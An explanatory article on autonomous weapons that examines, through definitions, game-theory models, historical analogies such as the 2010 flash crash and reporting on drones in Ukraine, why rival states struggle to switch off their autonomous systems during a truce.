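# Who switches off first? Autonomous weapons, kill switches and the difficulty of stopping together

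## What is the problem of who switches off first?

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. Armed forces already use some, from ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles to drones that pick out an object on the ground by camera. Public debate mostly concerns the people these weapons might kill by mistake and who would answer for it. Another problem arises when two hostile states both use such weapons and both want to end the fighting. The weapons keep attacking until something stops them, and each government has reasons to wait for the other to switch off first. Writers on strategy discuss parts of this problem under the terms recall, escalation control, war termination and credible assurance (a believable promise not to attack the other side if it complies).

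In a hypothetical case, states A and B face each other across a disputed strait, where each has 100 autonomous armed boats. Software aboard each boat compares radar and camera data with a stored description of enemy vessels, and the boat attacks when it finds a match. After some weeks of losses, both governments want to stop, and each would rather have all 200 boats idle than all 200 active. Three separate obstacles can still keep the boats fighting.

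A may be unable to stop all of its boats. Perhaps B is jamming the radio, or the satellite that relayed A's orders is gone, and the order to break off reaches only 90 of the 100 boats.

A may be able to stop its boats but unwilling to do so before B does. If A's boats go idle at noon and B's are still hunting at one o'clock, A could lose its fleet. B's admirals can see that they run the same risk, so B may also be unwilling to stop first.

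Or A may be unable to tell whether B has stopped. A boat drifting with its engine off looks much like one lying in wait. Aerial drones in the war in Ukraine present a similar difficulty. The Hindustan Times noted in *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* that a drone that follows a human's choice of target and one that makes its own choice can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in software and in who took the final decision. A's officers could likewise photograph B's boats without learning what the boats will do next.

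Solving one obstacle may not solve the others. A better radio would let A reach its ten stray boats but would give A no reason to switch off first. Inspectors aboard B's boats could confirm that the boats are idle, but A's strays would still be out of reach. The obstacles also make each other worse. If a stray sinks one of B's patrol vessels an hour into the truce, B cannot tell whether A failed to stop the boat or chose not to.

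*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) works through a scenario of this sort. The United States and China fight in the South China Sea and wreck much of each other's satellite communications in the first days. Before the links go down, the United States sends out a handful of stealthy autonomous submersibles programmed to sink any Chinese navy ship they meet. Two weeks later the UN brokers a ceasefire. One submersible, still out of contact, sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit that they cannot call the submersibles off until they rebuild their satellite network, and China walks out of the talks. Leys took the lesson from the strategist Thomas Schelling, who observed that coercion needs credible assurances as well as credible threats. A government cannot credibly assure an opponent that its attacks will stop if it has no way to call off its weapons.

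The same uncertainty might sometimes help. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet, and Russia blames a fault in the autonomous targeting. Nobody can check the claim, but the United States, which does not want a war, can use it as a face-saving reason to hold back. Leys allowed that leaders might blame the weapon's owner anyway. The excuse seems more likely to work after a single accident than while ten boats are still at sea, when B also has to worry about the next attack. These are all thought experiments, and Leys conceded that there was no historical record to test them against.

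### Autonomy and the human in the loop

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After activation, the weapon attacks when its sensors detect a signal, such as heat, shape, speed or sound, that fits a "target profile", a generalised description of the target. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. A weapon can meet this definition without using artificial intelligence. The definition does not include a drone that navigates by itself but attacks only targets a person has chosen.

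*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that sets American policy, uses nearly the same words and adds a category, the semi-autonomous weapon. Such a weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla of enemy vessels counts as a specific group, but a general class of target, such as one model of tank, does not. Under the directive, the same boats are semi-autonomous if A sends them against the six ships that left B's main harbour this morning and autonomous if A sends them to sink any B warship in the strait.

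Another common scheme sorts weapons by where the human stands in relation to a "loop" of observing, deciding and acting. Leys credited the three-part version to Human Rights Watch:

- With a human in the loop, a person selects the target and orders the attack.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks, but a supervisor can override it, that is, cancel or change a particular decision while the weapon operates.
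- With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks with nobody in a position to override.

The American definition of an autonomous weapon covers the last two. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) cautioned that these are not universally agreed legal categories, and that real control depends on the weapon's design, its deployment and whether an operator can intervene before it fires.

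One reason for the caution is that a supervisor may have too little time to intervene. The Phalanx, a gun that American warships carry as a last defence against missiles, has a setting in which it engages incoming missiles automatically, because waiting for a sailor's approval could mean losing the ship. A supervisor who has the right to override a weapon but only a second or two to do so is on the loop mostly in name. Another reason is that communication can fail. A's boats have a human on the loop while the radio works, but out of the loop when B jams it. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, disliked the whole scheme and preferred to describe how people and machines divide tasks, because the division can change during a mission. That approach is more useful for a truce, because what matters is who can intervene on the day of the ceasefire, whatever the arrangement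 was at launch.

### What "switching off" can mean

A government that promises to switch off its weapons could mean any of several acts, which pose quite different risks to the other side.

| Act | What A does | What B still has to worry about |
|---|---|---|
| Aborting one attack | A supervisor overrides a boat's decision to fire on a particular vessel | The boat keeps searching and may attack the next vessel |
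| Recall | A orders a boat to break off and return, or to become harmless | The order may not arrive, and the boat can sail again |
| Deactivation | A disables the boat's attack functions where it floats | A can turn them back on |
| Self-destruction or self-neutralisation | The boat blows itself up, or makes its own warhead inoperable | A's other boats |
| Stopping the whole force | A stops every boat and sends out no replacements | Strays, and boats B never knew about |

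A "kill switch" here is any way for the owner to make a deployed weapon stop attacking, so the term can cover most entries in the table. A weapon is non-recallable if its owner cannot stop it after launch, either by design or because contact has failed.

Existing rules and proposals mostly address weapons that malfunction or are misdirected. The Department of Defense requires that its forces be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems "that demonstrate unintended behavior". It also wants the weapons it classes as operator-supervised to be designed so that operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The ICRC wants a treaty to require effective supervision, timely intervention and deactivation or, where necessary, self-destruction or self-neutralisation. These demands are sensible for a single owner, but the boats in the strait are a different case because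 they are doing exactly what A and B built them to do. An order deactivating all of A's boats would satisfy A's own safety officers but might still leave B unconvinced, since A could reverse it as quickly as it can send a signal.

### Is a sea mine an autonomous weapon?

A modern sea mine sits on the seabed or hangs from a cable and explodes when the sound, magnetic field or pressure of a passing ship matches what it is set to detect. It meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon because somebody activates it, a sensor reading triggers the force, and nobody approves the particular strike. The ICRC describes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, but some are more sophisticated than others. The American CAPTOR is a torpedo in a capsule that waits underwater until it identifies the sonar signature of an enemy ship. Leys listed it among the autonomous weapons that operate furthest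 from any human.

The Department of Defense leaves mines out of its directive, but that only determines which rules apply to them, not whether they are autonomous. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) proposed a narrower definition of autonomy. It called a weapon "automatic" if it repeats pre-programmed actions within tight limits in a fairly controlled setting, as a ship's missile-defence gun does. It kept "autonomous" for weapons that will operate without supervision in open, changing surroundings against varied targets, perhaps learning as they go. By that definition, autonomous weapons were not yet operational in 2017. The paper acknowledged a large grey area, which includes mines because their actions are as fixed as a gun's, yet they work unsupervised in open water for a long time. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an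 Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still found no agreement on what the term means, although Outlook India reported that states accepted the basic elements of a definition in September 2026.

The broad definition is useful for the question of stopping because a mine with no receiver and a sophisticated boat with a dead radio are both unable to receive an order. The narrow definition is also useful because a boat, unlike a mine, can search for targets and react to what the enemy's boats do. Experience with mines is therefore a fair guide to what happens when a side cannot stop its weapons, but a poor guide to how two fleets of moving machines would affect each other.

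### Stability, escalation and the security dilemma

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little reason to strike first or to build up arms in fear of each other. Altmann and Sauer divided it into arms-race stability and crisis stability, drawing on definitions published in 1985 by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Arms-race stability is weak when one side's deployment is likely to provoke a response, and then a still larger deployment by the first side. Crisis stability is weak when the weapons themselves give leaders a reason to attack before they can gather reliable information and weigh the options. During the Cold War, missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a separate target, increased the fear of a first strike and therefore the pressure to launch on a warning of 10 to 30 minutes. In the strait, 100 idle boats that B could sink in an afternoon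 would have a similar effect.

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not. It can turn peace into war or make an existing war more violent, most gravely when a state moves from conventional to nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapons may reduce the risk of escalation in some ways and raise it in others. In one of Leys's scenarios, an American autonomous aircraft rams a Chinese drone to protect a piloted jet. No pilot dies, so neither public demands revenge, and the incident is less dangerous than one between piloted aircraft. But because the danger is lower, both governments send more autonomous patrols into the disputed area, which makes incidents more likely.

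The security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. The other state responds in kind, and both can end up worse off even though neither meant to attack. Suppose state A adds 50 boats to protect its shipping. State B can count the boats but doesn't know why A added them, so it adds 60. Altmann and Sauer argued that this spiral speeds up when a new technology promises a clear advantage and each side has to guess how far the other has progressed. They quoted Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only where events move faster than human reactions. He acknowledged, however, that a less scrupulous competitor might force it to reconsider. The dilemma also arises during a truce. If A keeps 20 boats running in case B cheats, it looks to B as if A is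 cheating.

### What is in use in 2026

The ICRC's list of weapons that are autonomous, or have an autonomous mode, includes mines, sensor-fused munitions (which detect a target by sensor before they detonate), some loitering munitions (drones that circle an area until they find a target), close-in guns such as the Phalanx, and active protection systems, which shoot down projectiles heading for a vehicle. Armed forces typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. For nearly all of them except mines, a human operator watches in real time and can intervene. The ICRC sees these limits on targets, locations and human supervision loosening.

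Most of the "AI drones" in Ukraine do not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. An operator picks the target, and software keeps tracking it and completes the attack if jamming cuts the link. The Hindustan Times described this "last-mile autonomy" as routine on both sides, and cited a claim by Ukraine's defence ministry that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of 2026. The Bulgarian outlet Dnes.bg also reported, in *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, that people still largely choose the targets. Such a drone can be semi-autonomous and still impossible to recall, because the operator cannot call off the attack once the link fails.

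Russia appears to have gone further. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) reported that Russia fielded at least one apparently fully autonomous model, the V2U, in early 2025, and that examples Ukrainians recovered late that year no longer had the external communications gear that would point to an operator. On July 6, 2026, a different Russian drone flew at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, missed, and killed three civilians. Operators had chosen the station. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by the Hindustan Times, the drone's software chose what to hit there, most likely propane tanks. One analyst told the investigators that these were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting, while Salon described the drone's autonomy as less comprehensive than the V2U's.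 The two descriptions differ on how much the software decided after people chose the location.

The American position is also unclear. According to a Bloomberg report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to anticipate systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That statement is consistent with the Phalanx having an automatic setting, because a weapon can be autonomous without AI. A presidential memorandum of June 5 also ordered the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive within 90 days.

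Nobody outside the armed forces can say with confidence how many autonomous weapons are in the field. Salon found no reliable estimates for Russia and Ukraine, and judged that drones with autonomous functions make up a small share of the millions of drones both sides have used. The Turkish outlet Anews wrote that public information often doesn't show how far a human took part in a given attack. At Zaporizhzhia, the evidence came from the wreckage of the drones, which had no antennas for reaching an operator. Specialists could also read the targeting code because the Russians had left the computer module unencrypted.

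## Why is it risky to be the first to switch off?

Suppose that states A and B can each reach all 100 of their boats, and that both governments want the fighting in the strait to end. Each must still give its order without knowing what the other will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can represent this problem in a table. The table gives the value of each outcome to A, with higher numbers being better. The values for B are the same with the roles reversed. The numbers are illustrative.

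| | B switches off | B stays on |
|---|---|---|
| **A switches off** | 4 | L |
| **A stays on** | 3 | 2 |

A gains most if both sides switch off, and less if it has the only active fleet in the strait. L is A's payoff if it switches off and B does not. L is normally below 2 because A's idle boats are then easy targets.

Let p be the probability, as A sees it, that B will stop. If A switches off, it can expect 4p + L(1 − p) on average. If A stays on, it can expect 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to 2 + p. Switching off is the better choice when 4p + L(1 − p) > 2 + p, or, rearranged:

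p > (2 − L)/(3 − L)

With L = 0, A should switch off only if it thinks B is more than 67 per cent likely to stop. If losing the boats would also leave A's ports open to attack, L might be −4, and the threshold would rise to about 86 per cent. At 75 per cent confidence that B will stop, A would switch off in the first case but keep fighting in the second, even though it wants peace just as much in both.

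The threshold depends on how much A loses from each of two possible mistakes. If A stays on when B stops, A loses one point (3 instead of 4). If A switches off when B stays on, A loses two points if L = 0 and six if L = −4. Schelling (1980) gave the general rule in a footnote in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Waiting is the better choice only if the odds that the other side will attack are lower than the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from waiting by mistake. For A to switch off, the odds that B stays on must therefore be below 1 to 2 in the milder case and 1 to 6 in the harsher one.

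Daniel Ellsberg was an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, when he wrote *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He asked how likely an American nuclear strike would have to seem before Soviet leaders preferred to strike first, and called this threshold the "critical risk". His formula is slightly different because he gave striking first the same value whatever the other side did. In A's case the critical risk is 33 per cent with L = 0 and 14 per cent with L = −4.

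Ellsberg also cared about how far a government was from its threshold, since a government with a wide margin can have a false alarm or a bad week without changing its decision. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure of B. Switching off then beats staying on by 0.7 points if L = 0, but by only 0.3 if L = −4. If one unexplained sonar contact lowered A's confidence to 85 per cent, A would do better to stay on if L = −4, but would still do better to switch off if L = 0.

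### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma?

The game in the table is a stag hunt. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, took the name from a story by Rousseau in which hunters who work together will catch a stag and eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, he eats a little and the others get nothing. All the hunters prefer the stag, but each may chase the rabbit because he is unsure what the others will do. Jervis listed some reasons for doubt: another hunter might not understand the situation, might be unable to control his impulses, or might distrust a third hunter.

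If being the only side switched on is worth 5 instead of 3, A should stay on however much it trusts B. When A is certain that B will stop, it gets 5 by staying on and 4 by switching off. When A is certain that B will not stop, it gets 2 by staying on and L by switching off. Staying on is better in both cases, and so at every value of p in between. More trust doesn't help, because it only makes A surer that B's boats will be defenceless. Both sides therefore keep fighting and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by stopping. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after two prisoners questioned separately, each of whom does better by accusing the other even though both would do better if neither talked.

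Reassurance can solve a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by making cheating less profitable. Which game two real rivals are in depends on whether a government with the only active fleet could use it to get something it wants more than peace. If A could sink B's idle boats in an afternoon and then take an island it has claimed for 50 years, the value may well be 5. Jervis gave several reasons why it might be lower: a military advantage may not win territory, the territory may not be worth having, and other states may start arming against a government that has just broken its word.

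The boundary between the two games is blurred in practice. If the value of being on alone is 3.9 and L is 0, the game is still formally a stag hunt, but A needs to be more than 95 per cent sure that B will switch off. A also has to guess B's payoffs. If A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B secretly values the upper hand at 5, then p cannot exceed 80 per cent. A will then stay on if L is −4, even though A does not intend to exploit B, and even if B does not intend to exploit A either.

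### Schelling and the reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling illustrated this last difficulty with an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects the burglar to shoot, and so on, until one of them fires because he fears the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

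Such fears seem likely to feed on each other, turning a small chance of attack into a large one. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of the book, Schelling tested whether this could happen between two rational players. He gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. He then gave each player a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, whether from irrationality, by accident, or because it secretly preferred war. Both players knew both probabilities.

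With a 20 per cent chance on each side, both players still preferred restraint, and each could see that the other did. With an 80 per cent chance on each side, both attacked at once. The limit in this example was 50 per cent, and both attacked if even one player exceeded it. If B is dangerously unreliable, A has to attack in self-defence. B can work this out, so B attacks too, even if A is perfectly reliable. Fear therefore either had no effect on the players' choices or made war certain, rather than multiplying the danger.

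In the case of the boats, one side's bad equipment can therefore make both sides unwilling to stop. If B knows that a fair number of A's boats ignore orders to break off, B has to allow for an attack by those boats whatever A intends. Improving A's radios might then do more to persuade B to switch off than improving B's own.

Schelling did find conditions in which each side's alarm gradually increases the other's. One is nervousness, where each man's trembling makes the other tremble more. Another is an imperfect warning system, which can have this effect even if nobody is nervous. A radar crew that wants to miss fewer bombers has to accept mistaking seagulls for bombers more often. When A's leaders think an attack is more likely, they sensibly tell their crews to react to weaker evidence. That makes an accidental attack by A more likely, so B's leaders do the same.

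Two paused fleets could make each other more likely to restart by accident. Suppose A's idle boats have orders to restart if an unknown vessel comes within 5 kilometres. After a tense night, A widens the distance to 10, which makes it harder for B to attack the boats while they are off but easier for a fishing boat to trigger a restart. B hears of it and widens its own distance. Both would be safer with the shorter distance, but Schelling saw that an agreement to keep it would be hard to enforce, because outsiders can't see the instructions that determine how readily a force reacts. He suggested working on the equipment instead. A richer side might pay to improve its rival's warning system, much as a business partner might buy a second padlock for a shared vault if the other partner couldn't afford one, accepting a limit on himself because the two can't do business without it.

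### What decides the cost of being off alone?

Jervis thought the fear of being exploited, which L measures here, drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before deciding. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about upheavals in Europe because the Channel let it wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions before responding. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and could not wait that long, so it interfered in other states early and often. Whether A resembles Britain or Austria depends on three things about its boats.

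The risk to A of switching off first depends on whether it can restart its boats before B's can strike. Suppose B's boats are 20 kilometres away and travel at 40 knots, so they need about 16 minutes to reach A's idle fleet. If A can notice the approach, decide what to do and restart its boats in less time than that, it meets the attack with an active fleet and is roughly back at 2, where both sides are on. If A's crews have removed the warheads and need two days to refit them, A loses the boats.

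L is the average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose being caught asleep is worth −4 and restarting in time is worth 2. With an even chance of restarting in time, L is −1 and the threshold for switching off is 75 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance, L is 1.4 and the threshold drops to about 38 per cent, so A could rationally stop even if it thought B more likely than not to cheat. Restarting the machines may be the smallest part of the delay, because sensors have to detect the attack and people have to believe it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article about nuclear risk, describes a similar pressure on governments to delegate the launch decision in advance if they fear losing a fast conventional war before they can make a reasoned choice. A might likewise let its boats restart themselves, which would save minutes but bring back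 the problem of the fishing boat.

Another drawback of quick restarts is that B's boats can restart just as fast. Altmann and Sauer noted that autonomy may depend on a checkbox on a screen, and that a state could change the software back within minutes of an inspection. When switching off is easy to undo, A learns very little from seeing B do it, and p ought to fall. The overall effect depends largely on distance. If both fleets can restart in 30 seconds and lie 16 minutes apart, neither side gains much by restarting first, provided each can see the other move. If the same fleets are drifting 500 metres apart, the side that restarts first may win before the other can react. Moving the fleets apart could therefore do more to support a pause than slowing the restart.

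The risk depends partly on how much of the force is switched off. A government that idles 30 of its 100 boats can lose those 30 if the other side cheats. If A needs 40 boats to keep its shipping lane open, it can idle 60, lose them all and still keep the lane open. Schelling reasoned similarly about limits on nuclear missiles, starting from the number a country could expect to have left after the enemy's first strike. This is part of the appeal of reducing forces in stages. A's other forces, such as coastal missiles and piloted aircraft, also matter because they make losing the boats less disastrous and give B something to lose by cheating. The nuclear article similarly argues that states have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI if they are confident they could retaliate after a first strike.

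**The risk depends partly on whether the weapons defend or attack.** A gun that can only shoot down incoming missiles does B no harm if A leaves it running, so the two sides could agree to idle the hunting boats and keep the guns. Jervis argued that the security dilemma nearly disappears when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and defence is at least as strong as attack. Similarly, in the naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of America's and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, so that each would find it hard to attack the other at home. Autonomous weapons are not always clearly one or the other. Altmann and Sauer pointed to defensive systems that automatically fire back at the source of an attack. They also expected swarms of small drones to favour whoever strikes first, because swarms can attack from many directions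 at once and are hard to defend against.

The location of idle weapons may matter as much as their type. Jervis observed that weapons that are easy to destroy before launch give both sides a reason to move first, while warships in a well-protected port do not. Ellsberg's example was a plan to put American missiles on fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would do little to deter one. But they would make an American first strike more damaging, and so give Soviet leaders more reason to fear waiting. A hundred idle boats anchored in the open off B's coast would likewise be easy for B to destroy and give B more reason to fear waiting. In a defended harbour at home, the same boats would be harder to hit and further from anything they could attack.

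### Why a promise may not help

Two governments can both prefer peace and still fail to sign or keep an agreement. The political scientist James Fearon examined why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and money, so there should usually be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One of his explanations for why they fight anyway is the commitment problem: neither side can bind itself to keep the settlement, and no higher authority can force it to. He compared them to two gunslingers with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can safely accept the other's word.

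Fearon showed how an advantage in striking first can leave no settlement that both sides would keep. Suppose A has a 70 per cent chance of winning the strait if it attacks first and a 30 per cent chance if B does, and that a war would inflict losses on each side worth 15 per cent of the strait's value. A will not keep to a settlement that gives it less than 55 per cent of the strait (70 minus 15). B also wants at least 55 per cent, for the same reason, so no division satisfies both. If the chances are instead 60 and 40 per cent, each side will accept 45 per cent and a deal is possible. In general, a settlement is possible only if the advantage of striking first is no greater than the two sides' combined losses from war. When one side switches off its fleet within reach of an active one, the side that is still on gains a very large advantage from striking first.

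Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of commitment problem to a common cause, a large and rapid shift in the balance of power. A state that is about to become stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength. Such shifts usually take years, as when one economy outgrows another, but an order to switch off can cause one in a minute. B may sincerely promise restraint at 11:59 to a rival with 100 active boats, but at 12:01 it has to keep that promise to a rival with none.

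Jervis added that leaders cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, because they may change their minds and new people come to power. So A has to consider both what B wants today and what it will want next month. A state can sometimes make its promise more believable by giving up the ability to break it, but it gives up very little by switching off a machine that it can restart in seconds.

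### Where the model is too simple

In the model, B is a single decision-maker, but in practice a president may order the stop while an admiral delays it. If A thinks the president is 90 per cent likely to give the order and the navy 80 per cent likely to carry it out, p is only 72 per cent, which is enough when L = 0 but not when L = −4. Schelling noticed that a divided government could also bring back the gradual spiral that his rational players avoided. If a cabinet votes on whether to attack and its members tolerate different levels of risk, each rise in the perceived danger adds a few votes for attacking, which makes the other side's cabinet more anxious in turn.

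Officials can also leave the best outcome out of their calculations. Jervis quoted a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, only Russia did, or both did, and on that basis favoured building, without mentioning the possibility that neither would build.

A shutdown also has to last. If there is a 2 per cent chance each day that B switches its boats back on, the chance that they stay off throughout a 30-day truce is only about 55 per cent, below even the milder threshold. But repetition can also help, as Jervis pointed out, because in a game without a fixed end each side can punish cheating by going back to fighting. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoff of 5, if B cheats today, it gets 5 once and then 2 in every later round, instead of 4 in every round. B therefore gains nothing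 by cheating as long as it values each round at least a third as much as the one before it. The threat works only if A still has a fleet to punish B with, so it may not deter a single attack that sinks all 100 boats.

States do sometimes stop alone. The Soviet Union halted its nuclear tests in August 1985 for about a year and a half while the United States continued to test. This fits the model, because the Soviet Union kept its existing warheads and could start testing again, so it lost little by stopping alone.

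A state may also stop alone because fighting on has become worse than being exploited. If heavy losses reduce A's payoff to −5 when both sides stay on, and switching off alone is worth −4, then in the stag hunt A should switch off whatever B does. If the upper hand is worth 5, the same losses turn the prisoner's dilemma into Chicken, in which each side would rather give way than go on fighting but hopes the other will give way first. Each side then has a reason to look as if it will never stop.

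## Can opposing autonomous systems keep each other fighting?

While two governments consider whether to stop, their weapons keep reacting to each other. A's and B's boats may both follow cautious rules, but A's programmers wrote theirs without seeing B's. Together, the two sets of rules can start a fight that neither government ordered, or restart one that both had just ended.

Suppose the fleets are drifting 500 metres apart during a lull, and nobody on either side plans to attack. The following exchange could take six seconds.

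| Time | What happens | The rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Sunlight glints off one of A's boats. Software on a B boat classifies the glint as a rocket launch, and the boat speeds up and swerves. | B: evade first, confirm later |
| 1 second | The swerve points B's boat at A's line. The nearest A boat classifies this as a ramming attack and fires. | A: treat a fast approach at close range as an attack |
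| 2 seconds | Three B boats fire at the boat that fired. | B: any boat may defend another |
| 4 seconds | Twelve A boats fire back. | A: if several enemies open fire, the whole squadron responds |
| 6 seconds | Every B boat within range fires. | B: in a general attack, fire before the enemy can sink you |

Altmann and Sauer suggested the glint, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction as possible triggers. They expected the software to react within a split second, because a boat that waits may be sunk before it can fire its missiles. Afterwards each navy could sincerely report that it had only defended itself, because B's log would begin with a rocket launch and A's with an attempted ramming, though neither happened.

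No supervisor could have stopped the exchange in time. Suppose an officer needs 2 seconds to notice an alarm, 20 to work out what is happening and 60 to reach somebody with the authority to stop it, and the order takes another 5 to arrive. The total is 87 seconds, more than 14 times as long as the whole exchange. Even this estimate is optimistic, since Altmann and Sauer allowed a few minutes for human deliberation. And an order from A's officer would stop only A's boats, leaving them idle under fire from B's.

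During the Cold War, officers had minutes or hours to check a warning of nuclear attack before the attack could arrive. Sunlight reflecting off clouds and a training tape loaded by accident both produced false warnings. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, a judgement he could not have made in six seconds.

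Whether an exchange of fire grows or dies out depends on how strongly each side's rules make it respond. Suppose each shot by A draws r shots from B on average, and each shot by B draws s shots from A. One shot by A then leads to an average of r × s more shots by A in the next round. If r and s are both 1.5, the product is 2.25, and a single shot by A leads to about 58 shots by A in the fifth round after it. If the product is below 1, the firing dies out.

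A can therefore make the exchange die out without B's help. If A rewrites its rules so that s falls to 0.6, the product is 0.9, and one stray shot leads on average to a total of 10 shots by A and 15 by B. But A then takes more fire than it returns, which its admirals may refuse to accept.

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon produced a harmless version of the same loop with an out-of-print biology textbook. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out their formulas from the prices. One seller's software kept its price just below the other's, and the second seller's software kept its price about 27 per cent above the first's. Each rule makes some commercial sense alone, but together they raised both prices by roughly 27 per cent a round. From a starting price of $100, about 52 rounds would take the book to $23.7 million, the price Altmann and Sauer reported. One of the sellers noticed before anyone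 had bought a copy.

### The flash crash of 2010

A flash war is fighting that opposing automated systems start or widen faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Altmann and Sauer drew the comparison in 2017, and Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, brought it to a wider audience in his 2018 book *Army of None*.

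Prices were already falling at 2.32 that afternoon, when a fund manager's program began selling E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought the contracts for about nine minutes and then sold heavily for three. Their selling raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. If the traders' computers traded 10,000 contracts among themselves in a minute, the program would sell 900 in the next, even though no new buyer had appeared.

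FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that between 2.32 and 2.45, investors cutting their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts, including about 35,000 from the one program. Investors increasing theirs bought only about 50,000. Middlemen had to take the rest, and they did not want to keep them.

At 28 seconds past 2.45, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the contracts trade, paused trading in them for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back and prices began to rise. Slides by the American market regulator, the SEC (2010), also date the rebound from this pause. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2.51, as prices rose. The pause broke the spiral by stopping every machine from reacting to the others, without switching off the program that helped to start it.

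The New York Stock Exchange had a rule that slowed trading in a share when its price moved too sharply, but rival exchanges trading the same shares did not. Euromoney's *FX comment* reported the regulators' early hypothesis that this difference had made the flash crash worse, because so much trading had moved to other exchanges. In June 2010 the SEC approved a common rule that required every American exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explained. An advisory committee later judged that the Chicago pause had worked well, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported its concern that five seconds might be too short when big news breaks.

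### Why nobody can halt a battle this way

An exchange can pause trading because every order passes through its computers. It stops all traders at the same instant, so none of them loses by stopping first. The exchanges also cancelled many of that day's most extreme trades, but nobody can undo a sinking. In the strait, A and B can each pause their own boats, but no third party can pause both sides. Altmann and Sauer drew the same contrast between stock exchanges and international politics.

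The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* concedes that combat lacks central control and proposes a treaty to make up for it. The treaty would define a measure of escalation, based on factors such as how quickly the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon was growing, and require all autonomous weapons to contain a circuit breaker. If the measure rose too fast, every side's weapons would pause or scale back their attacks, while surveillance kept running so that commanders could see what was happening.

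This would solve the timing problem if it worked, because nobody would have to stop first. But A would still have to trust that B's boats contained the circuit breaker and that B had not disabled it. The proposal also raises the concern that an aggressor might take what it wanted while staying just below the threshold. In the six-second exchange, the two sides' sensors also recorded different events, so a breaker that relied on each side's own data could pause one fleet and leave the other running. A neutral sensor network might help, though an enemy would then have a reason to attack it or feed it false data.

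Autonomous weapons are also harder to test than trading programs. Traders meet each other's programs every day, and regulators can study the records. A navy can test its boats against its best guess at the enemy's software, but it can't test them against the actual software before a crisis. Altmann and Sauer thought the interaction of two fully autonomous swarms would therefore be unpredictable. But they added that this loop between machines doesn't arise if only one side has autonomous weapons, and that the danger of accidentally attacking their own side gives armed forces a reason to keep people involved.

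### Reasons to doubt a flash war

Many weapons take too long to reach their targets for a fight to run at machine speed. If the fleets are 20 kilometres apart, a missile flying at 300 metres a second needs more than a minute to arrive, and a boat needs about 16 minutes. An officer who needs 87 seconds to intervene would be too late to stop the first salvo but could stop much of what followed. The six-second exchange was possible only because the boats were close together. Distance therefore slows the loop and also makes it safer to switch off first.

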